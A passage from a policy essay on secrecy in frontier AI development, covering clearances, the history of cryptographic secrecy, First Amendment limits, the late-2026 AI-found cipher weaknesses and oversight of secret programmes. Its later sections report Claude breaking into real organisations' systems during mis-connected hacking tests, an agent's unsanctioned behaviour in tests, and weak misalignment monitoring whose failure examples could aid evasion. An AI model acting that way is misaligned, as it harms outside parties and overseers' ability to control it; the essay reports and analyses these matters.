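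Other official figures look better because they count only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. By that measure, vetting for the most sensitive positions across the government took 148 days early in 2026, down from 220 in summer 2025 but still above the target of 75 (Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026)). All these numbers deserve some caution, since GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found significant problems with the reliability of the government's data.

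About 80 per cent of people going through government vetting can start work on the basis of a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had reported. That figure covers all kinds of government jobs, and people who start this way may not yet be allowed to read the most closely held secrets their job involves.

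An eight-month wait for a clearance is a nuisance in most defence work, but in AI it is more than twice as long as the best open-weight model has recently lagged behind closed ones. A project that hired 500 people without clearances would lose about 330 person-years of work on classified methods, though they could do unclassified work while they waited.

The United States normally gives clearances only to citizens, with narrow exceptions, so a secret project would lose many of the best candidates, as Harris and Harris warned. Several figures show how much American AI talent comes from abroad:

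- International students earn more than half of American master's degrees in AI-related subjects, according to Myers (2026), in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*.
- People who are not US citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, and about 70 per cent of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers were born abroad, according to Lawfare.
- When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers. All were immigrants and seven were born in China (The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025)).

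These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because many immigrants become citizens. The relevant number is the share of frontier researchers who are not citizens, and there doesn't seem to be a good public figure for it. Vetting would also be slower and harder for researchers born in China, even those who are citizens, because officials fear Chinese espionage.

The supply of foreign researchers may be shrinking anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States keeps the top Chinese AI researchers it already has, but more talented researchers now seem to stay in China from the start. A project that told foreign students they could never join the most interesting work would give them another reason to stay home.

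Pay is a further obstacle if the government employs the researchers directly. Its main salary scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how common such offers were. Most plans for a national project would avoid the government scale by leaving researchers on a company's payroll, but the government would then have to match industry salaries in the contract.

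### When AI does the research

Automation would reduce most of these staffing problems. If models ran most of the experiments, a secret project might need 100 researchers instead of 1,000. It could hire only citizens, clear them in one batch, and afford to pay them.

A small team would also leak less. If, for illustration, each person with access had a one in a thousand chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63 per cent with 1,000 people and under 10 per cent with 100. This comparison probably overstates the small team's advantage, since each of its members would know far more than a member of the large one.

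Secrecy means fewer people can check the work. If 100 researchers can each examine ten results a week properly and the models produce 100,000 a week, the researchers can check only one in a hundred. An open project has the same shortage of reviewers on its own staff, but it can publish its results for other groups to test with their own people and models.

A secret project could use AI to check AI. This works well when a computer can verify the result, as with a formal proof, or when someone can rerun the experiment, but it works badly for questions such as whether a safety test measures what its designers think it does. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, so a second copy is a weaker check than a rival laboratory. The project could use models from several companies, but that is harder if the government has merged those companies into one.

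An AI model that had read everything in the programme could connect results from teams who never meet, much as the weekly meeting did at Los Alamos. It would also be an ideal target for a spy, because anyone able to question it freely could learn what was in every compartment. Managers could instead give each team a copy that had read only that team's files, which would be safer but would lose most of the benefit.

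None of this would help researchers without access to the secret work, whose lost inventions Gross and de Rassenfosse were counting. Automation could make their losses bigger, because a university group with good AI tools can do more with a published idea in a year than a 1940s firm could. It would also help them find the hidden idea sooner on their own, so secrecy could prevent more inventions while keeping the idea hidden for less time.

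## Control of research outside government: the case of cryptography

A government can classify what its own staff and contractors discover, but outsiders may discover the same things, as happened in cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes. Until the 1970s intelligence agencies did nearly all the serious work in the field and had strong reasons to keep it secret. If a good cipher goes on sale abroad, an agency can read fewer foreign messages, and if someone publishes a way to break a code, the people using that code change it. Then university mathematicians took up the subject, using only paper and ordinary computers.

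### What the agencies knew first

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and recipient must agree on a secret key beforehand, which is inconvenient for armies and nearly impossible for strangers. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in an internal paper that people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Each person would publish one key for encrypting messages and keep private another for decrypting them. Ellis had no practical method, but Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in late 1973. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon worked out a related way for two strangers to agree on a key. GCHQ made little use of these discoveries, partly because computers were too slow.

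Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same idea in November 1976, with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a system almost identical to Cocks's. GCHQ was therefore about three to seven years ahead, depending on which step one counts. It did not disclose its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then banks and websites depended on the American versions. Britain got very little from this secret, because nearly everyone with a use for the idea was outside the agency.

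In the mid-1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as its Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Security Agency had reviewed the design, and IBM would not explain how it had chosen some of the cipher's internal tables, so outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing how it scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. The technique broke several other ciphers but worked surprisingly poorly against DES.

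Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept quiet, because an explanation would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost its advantage over other countries.

A private company kept this kind of attack secret for about 16 years because it had agreed to. Hardly anyone outside the agencies was working on such ciphers in the 1970s, which probably explains why the secret lasted. The secrecy harmed other designers. In 1987 the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL that turned out to be badly vulnerable to the attack.

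The experts working in secret seem to have missed linear cryptanalysis, a different technique that Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published in 1993. The American tables have no special resistance to it. This is good evidence for Kantrowitz's argument that a small open field would notice things that large secret ones overlooked.

### Letters, orders and a voluntary scheme

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, to warn that its members might be breaking export law by publishing cryptography or discussing it at meetings with foreigners present. Journalists soon found out that he worked for the NSA, though he had written as a private member. MIT stopped mailing out copies of the Rivest, Shamir and Adleman paper while its lawyers considered the question. At a conference that October, Hellman read out his students' results himself, because Stanford's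 lawyer had warned that the students would be more exposed than a professor if the government prosecuted.

In April 1978, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who had applied to patent a cipher device developed with National Science Foundation funding. It imposed another on Carl Nicolai and three fellow inventors in Seattle, who had designed a voice scrambler for radios and telephones with their own money. Violating either order was punishable by prison. Davida's university protested, reporters took up the story, and the government withdrew his order in about six weeks. It withdrew the order on Nicolai's group in October.

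In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before publishing ideas about cryptography. Officials did not publicise the advice, and the rules stayed in place.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group at the American Council on Education, with Davida dissenting, recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and the author could refuse. Many researchers cooperated, and by most accounts the agency asked for few changes. This was a sensible compromise for the early 1980s, since the NSA learned what academics were doing and researchers avoided the new law that Inman had warned might otherwise come.

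But the scheme depended on voluntary cooperation, and two later cases showed the limits of official control. In January 1987 the patent office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on a method of proving identity that Shamir had invented with two colleagues. They had done the work in Israel and already lectured on it abroad. The government soon withdrew the order. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, who had been one of Hellman's students. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

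### Export licences and Bernstein

Export law classed encryption software with weapons, which gave the government its strongest control over civilian cryptography. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Officials didn't apply the same rules to printed books, so supporters of PGP printed its human-readable source code, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

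Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need a licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued to challenge the licensing rules. The government argued that it was regulating what the software did, while Bernstein argued that programmers explain ideas to one another in source code, as mathematicians do in equations. The trial judge agreed with Bernstein. In May 1999 two of three appeals judges did too, finding that the rules gave officials too much discretion and no firm deadline.

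That ruling is less useful as a precedent than people often suppose. The appeals court withdrew it that autumn so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the panel could decide. Programmers could then post encryption source code online if they notified the government. Software companies had lobbied hard for the change because foreign rivals were selling strong encryption without such limits.

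The export rules did hold back encryption for years, and in the 1990s American companies sold deliberately weakened versions of their software abroad. But in 2015, 15 years after the government dropped the restriction, researchers showed that many websites still accepted the weakened ciphers and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### The hydrogen bomb article and the fusion company

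Cryptography never had an equivalent of Restricted Data, the legal category that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it is created. Two cases from the 1970s show how much more a government can do to control research when it has such a category.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on interviews and public sources. The government sued. According to Zhang and Henderson, it argued that although the science was public, the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren blocked the article that March. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

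The injunction lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher helping the defence found a mistakenly declassified government report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by an amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. Officials had the strongest secrecy law in the country and a sympathetic judge, but they could not stop another amateur from doing what Morland had done.

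They had more success with KMS Fusion, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that hoped to generate power by squeezing pellets of hydrogen fuel with lasers. The physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb, so the Atomic Energy Commission treated the company's ideas as Restricted Data. It also suspected that some of them came from secret government work, because Keith Brueckner, the physicist behind them, had advised the government on such work. The Commission first held up the research and then, in 1971, let the company continue at its own expense under secrecy rules.

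KMS accepted those terms, and in 1974 it reported the first fusion reactions from laser compression. It could not discuss its best ideas freely with possible investors or other scientists, and it later came to depend on government contracts. Officials declassified most of this field in the 1990s. The Commission could control KMS because the company, unlike Hansen, had a laboratory, a payroll and a need for official goodwill.

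### What American law would allow for AI

A prior restraint is a government ban on publishing something, as opposed to a punishment afterwards. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

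Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this test if the government uses a classification scheme to stop people from publishing AI research. They point out that marking information secret is not itself a restraint. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when *The New York Times* got them, and the restraint began when officials asked a court to stop the newspaper. If an official marked a professor's training method Secret, the constitutional question would arise when the government tried to stop her from posting it.

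Most AI research would be hard to suppress under that test. In September 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction, whereas the judge in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. The government has better evidence today, because AI models can now find and exploit thousands of software flaws. But a more efficient training method would cause harm only if somebody trained a model with it and somebody then misused that model. A complete attack on a cipher that banks were using would come much closer to meeting the test.

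Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic research and probably protects a company's research too, though a court might give commercial work less protection. They think the government could restrict model weights more easily, because people write training algorithms in a readable language and discuss them with colleagues, as Bernstein did with Snuffle, while weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody debates individually. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The appeals court in Bernstein's case expressed no opinion on object code, so the question is still open, although Mark and Scher say the court declined to protect it.

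Later cases support Mark and Scher's argument better. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that code can be speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did. A court could treat a limit on releasing weights the same way. A critic would reply that a language model's function is to produce text, so its function is harder to separate from its expression than a DVD program's. Researchers also need weights to check one another's claims about how models work. Mark and Scher's view seems likely to prevail for a model proven capable of serious harm, and less likely to prevail for an ordinary one.

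Congress could also require companies to get a licence before releasing a model, which would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts demand of licensing schemes that affect speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden of proof on the government. They also cite a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful negotiation to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was planning an attack on the United States. Officials might use the same reasoning to justify limits on a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons. Mark and Scher think judges may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract, and that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

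The government already has a law controlling nuclear information, and Zhang and Henderson argue that an open-weight model might itself be Restricted Data. The law punishes people who share such data with reason to believe that others will use it to injure the United States. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren more or less took that belief for granted once he had decided the information was dangerous. AI companies often warn that future models could help people build nuclear weapons, and if Zhang and Henderson are right, a prosecutor could use those warnings as evidence against the companies.

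Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach here. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. If anyone with a good AI model can do the same, controlling plutonium more tightly would probably protect people better than keeping designs secret.

The government's simplest way around the First Amendment is to have people agree to restrictions. People who receive clearances sign agreements to protect what they learn, and many must submit their writing for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. The government could likewise require AI researchers to sign an agreement before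 letting them do the work, even if it could not otherwise forbid them to publish.

### October to December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had made "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). They added that the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA used stronger language in its own announcement the same day, calling the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

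These two positions are compatible. Spies can store messages they can't read and wait for a way to decrypt them. Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries were already doing this. The NSA told the operators of military and intelligence networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer ciphers that should withstand quantum computers. President Trump had already ordered a quicker move in June, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

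Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum method for attacking two of the newer ciphers two days before the warning, and many readers assumed the warning was about that method. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that independent cryptographers thought the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. An unnamed official told *The Wall Street Journal* that the government was worried about a different discovery. Hindustan Times reprinted the Journal's report in *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

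The companies confirmed this on 5 December in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used ciphers.

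Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

All the claims about pauses and new rules come from unnamed sources. *The New York Times*, The Information and Reuters first reported much of this, and Faisal summarised their reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) and *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026). VandeHei added claims of his own in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026).

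| Reported claim | Reported by | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency | *The New York Times* | The companies' joint statement does not mention a request |
| Anthropic has held off since October, OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop in mid-November, and Google's work came almost to a standstill in November | Reuters and The Information | VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied |
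| The NSA has proposed clearances for people in industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do with models | Reuters, from two people | Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them |
| The companies think they could plausibly break current encryption with enough computing power | Axios | The companies have confirmed only that they found weaknesses |
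| The administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models | Axios | VandeHei names no model and no source |

The pause is probably real, since several news organisations reported it separately, but its extent is unclear. The news agency AFP thought the joint statement showed that the companies were still running tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Citing her view could mean that the work continues, or that the companies were politely objecting to a pause they had agreed to.

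If the NSA did make the request, it had no obvious legal power to compel the companies. An official ordinarily cannot classify research that a company pays for itself, Restricted Data covers only nuclear matters, and a secrecy order requires a patent application. But the NSA belongs to the Department of War, and Anthropic was still fighting that department's supply-chain ruling in court. A company in that position may not feel free to refuse. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use threats against private parties to suppress speech, but a company would have to complain before a judge could consider whether officials had done so.

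### 1978 and 2026 compared

In the 1970s the NSA wanted to limit the spread of strong ciphers because foreigners who used them would be harder to spy on. If Davida, Hellman and the MIT group had given in, the public would have had weaker protection. In 2026 the agency is urging everyone to adopt stronger ciphers and reportedly wants to limit the spread of attacks. Keeping an attack secret for a while gives people time to replace whatever it breaks, so the NSA's bad record with Davida and Nicolai is a poor argument against a short pause now.

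That record is a better argument against giving the NSA a permanent first look at research. The agency protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, so it could tell defenders about a weakness or secretly exploit it. With differential cryptanalysis it did some of both, letting IBM strengthen the American cipher while designers in other countries went on making vulnerable ones. A rule that gave the NSA the first look without a deadline for telling the public would let it do the same again.

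The discoverers also behave differently. Davida and Bernstein were academics who wanted to publish and were willing to fight the government in public. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't want to publish these methods, and both profit from good relations with officials. The First Amendment protects people who want to speak, so courts are unlikely to rule on an arrangement that satisfies both sides. The closest precedent is IBM's silence after 1974, which outsiders didn't know about for 20 years.

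IBM faced little competition in discovering what it kept secret, but AI companies may face a great deal. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they did not say whether they had found the same ones. Public closed models have recently been three to seven months ahead of open-weight ones. Unreleased models are further ahead, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

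OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, so keeping the attack secret for about six months might protect them. Most organisations will need much longer. In March 2026, Google brought its target forward to 2029, according to Sabin. Some devices have encryption built into their hardware that nobody can update. New ciphers also can't protect messages that spies have already stored, so only secrecy about the attack still protects those.

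VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. Pausing research, unlike keeping its results secret, leaves no new discovery to steal, which matters when the companies' security may not stop a determined state. But if a rival is close to finding a weakness anyway, a pause means that the rival finds it first and defenders get no warning. Pausing for a few months while the companies secure their systems makes sense. An indefinite pause would make sense only if no one outside American companies could do the work, and the companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".

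The reported limits on commercial users would be new. In 1978 the patent office could forbid Davida to disclose his device, but no official could take away the tools he used for research. If companies and the NSA agree that models should refuse to look for weaknesses in ciphers, a university cryptographer without special permission would lose one of the best tools in her field, even though no official had banned her from publishing. The companies could give recognised researchers access, as Anthropic did for selected defenders with Mythos Preview. Without such an exception, academics would probably switch to open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

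Suppose a cryptographer outside government found a serious weakness and announced that she would publish it. The government could ask her to wait, and a responsible cryptographer probably would, since researchers in this field often give defenders notice. If she refused, officials would have to persuade a judge that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Her lawyers would need only to cite a statement from three federal agencies that the weaknesses known in December 2026 posed no immediate and widespread threat, and ask the government to show what had changed since then.

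## Safety and accountability inside secret programmes

When a research programme is secret, usually only people inside it can report that it is dangerous or breaking the law. American rules forbid officials to classify information to hide crime, error or embarrassment, but two official inquiries in the 1990s found that officials had done so anyway.

### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for its civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of the metal, so that they could set exposure limits for workers at the bomb plants. They seem to have told almost none of the patients that the injections contained plutonium.

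On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, writing for the Commission, told Oak Ridge to classify as Secret, and not release, any documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He gave no military reason. He added that the Commission's general manager had prohibited further work of this kind, yet doctors in San Francisco injected the last patient that July. Because both the ban and the experiments were secret, nobody outside could point out that the doctors had ignored the ban.

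In 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter in Albuquerque, identified several of the patients who had been injected with plutonium. President Clinton then appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which concluded in 1995 that officials had often kept such records secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million over 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium, after secrecy had delayed the lawsuits by about half a century.

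In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium works deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, apparently to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. That purpose could justify secrecy in 1949, but people living downwind did not learn of the release until 1986.

The committee's findings don't show that secrecy caused most of the abuse. It counted nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that probably harmed nobody, and doctors published many of the results. Publishing results also didn't prevent abuse in the Tuskegee study. The US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis from 1932 to 1972, while its doctors wrote journal articles about the study for decades. But because the study wasn't classified, Peter Buxtun, a former employee, could take his documents to a reporter in 1972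 without risking prison for revealing secrets, and the study ended within months.

### The Moynihan Commission

In 1997 a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan published the first broad review of government secrecy that Congress had ordered in 40 years. Its 12 members, including Jesse Helms, one of the most conservative senators, and John Deutch, who had just left the CIA, were unanimous. They described secrecy as a form of regulation but said that, unlike with other kinds, the public cannot know how much of it there is. They thought officials too often used it to keep people from understanding how the government made policy.

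Moynihan thought secrecy could keep even a president uninformed. He argued that the Army never told Harry Truman about the decoded messages that exposed Klaus Fuchs, although historians still dispute this. If he was right, the person nominally in charge of a secret AI programme, as well as the public, might not know what it had found.

The commission wanted Congress to put the classification system into law. Congress did not, and most of the system still rests on an executive order that any president can rewrite.

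### A framework that nobody outside can read

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The scheme is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it the administration's first direct involvement in pre-release testing of frontier models, and said the National Security Agency would run the classified benchmarks. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, officials would also use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

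The White House finished its framework for the reviews by its 1 August deadline but has not published it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive".

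Officials have good reasons to classify tests of hacking ability, but withholding an unclassified document is harder to defend. To classify it, an official would have had to identify the damage that disclosure would do and set an end date for the classification. The White House avoided both requirements by leaving the document unclassified and not releasing it.

Staff at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, praised the order's classified benchmarks as part of the foundation that the government would need as AI improved. A fellow at the Federation of American Scientists is working on a proposal to add independent assessments and published criteria for choosing trusted partners, according to the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected to the secrecy and wrote to the White House asking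 for the framework. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

By early September the dispute had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. Hale (2026) reported the suit in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI. The advocacy group Protect Democracy criticised the agencies for revealing so little. Nobody has published evidence of corruption, but the administration can't easily disprove the allegation while the document stays hidden, so it loses some trust even if the reviews are honest.

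### The American and British testers

The Commerce Department also has a small AI testing centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its public reports had stopped. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

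The account of the new reporting line comes from two unnamed former officials. Some people think working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear the White House could soften or bury the centre's findings. Both could happen, and outsiders can't tell whether they have if the centre doesn't publish.

Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes. In 2026 it released the estimates of how far open-weight models trail in hacking, and a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that report. Because the institute reports accidents in its own laboratory, people have some reason to believe its other reports. But it needs access to American models, and in 2026 Washington asked companies to withhold some from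 Britain. The institute had regained access by mid-October, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*.

In September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start without them.

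An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a regulator to inspect them. AI auditors have no such regulator, and it isn't clear whether they will publish anything. The Associated Press noted that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

### What METR saw

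In August 2026 Anthropic released a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, read the internal version, which gave it an unusual chance to compare what a company publishes with what it knows.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of much harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

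Anthropic may have had honest reasons for leaving them out. An example of a monitor failing can show others how to evade it, so a company often has the best security reason to remove the passages that embarrass it most. An outsider can't tell whether a redaction is careful or self-serving without seeing the missing text.

METR's terms of access were also restrictive. For the October review, it had only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the review's conclusions did not change. For a second review in November, METR had extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. It added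 that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a threshold the company had rewritten since its previous risk report.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk. Earlier, after assessing four companies in the spring, METR had been able to write in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that nothing important was missing beyond what it noted in the text. Readers can learn from such a statement how much of the evidence is withheld, without seeing any of it. A government could let the inspectors of a classified programme publish the same kind of statement.

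Having to show records to an outsider can also expose mistakes. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

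Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Outside inspectors could not repeat that by hand. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as its employees. If each of them read 200 transcripts every working day, they would need about 30 years to read the flagged ones alone. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory, and compared them with the much larger teams that examine big banks.

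### Concentrated power

Secrecy can also hide deliberate abuse. A leader who wants to spy on opponents normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or talk to a reporter. Aschenbrenner's trust in generals to refuse illegal orders depends on this need for human cooperation. AI that does these people's work removes that protection. If automation reduced a secret project's staff, the project would be easier to guard, but fewer people might object to abuse.

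Dean Ball drafted much of the 2025 AI Action Plan while working at the White House. In a June 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said he was worried that intelligence agencies, mainly the NSA, would run the pre-release tests and keep the details classified. He expected officials to decide which abilities to restrict without the public knowing what existed. He thought a government monopoly on frontier AI could be very dangerous for civil liberties, whoever was president.

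Ball also argued that secrecy would lead to worse decisions. He compared society to a computer with many processors, since millions of people work out at once how to handle each new AI ability. An open legislative process can draw on what they learn, he said, but a small group of busy officials can't. He described the administration as "improvising an AI governance regime from scratch" with about 20 people, most of whom knew little about AI. He wanted Congress involved and more of the process made public.

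Ball was about to join OpenAI, which would benefit if the government interfered less with its releases. But he had criticised the order when Trump signed it, and he was fair to the NSA, calling its staff excellent and noting reports that it had honoured Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He mostly fears where the arrangement could lead, because the June order lets the government test models but does not give it control of them.

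President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that such appointments treat model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy, and push aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. EFF, a digital rights group, had raised a related worry about President Biden's AI memorandum for the security agencies. Companies already hide how their models work, and classification could add a second layer of secrecy, enforced by criminal penalties.

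Keeping AI in private hands doesn't remove the danger of concentrated power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines how concentrated power would be even if several companies continued separately. A single project would ease the race between companies, but everyone would depend on whoever ran it. The government could reduce that dependence by having the central project only train and safety-test the basic model, and letting several companies turn it into products.

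### Checks that can work in secret

Defenders of secret programmes can reply that a programme kept secret from the public need not be secret from everyone. The most detailed plan is in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development but takes no position on whether it should.

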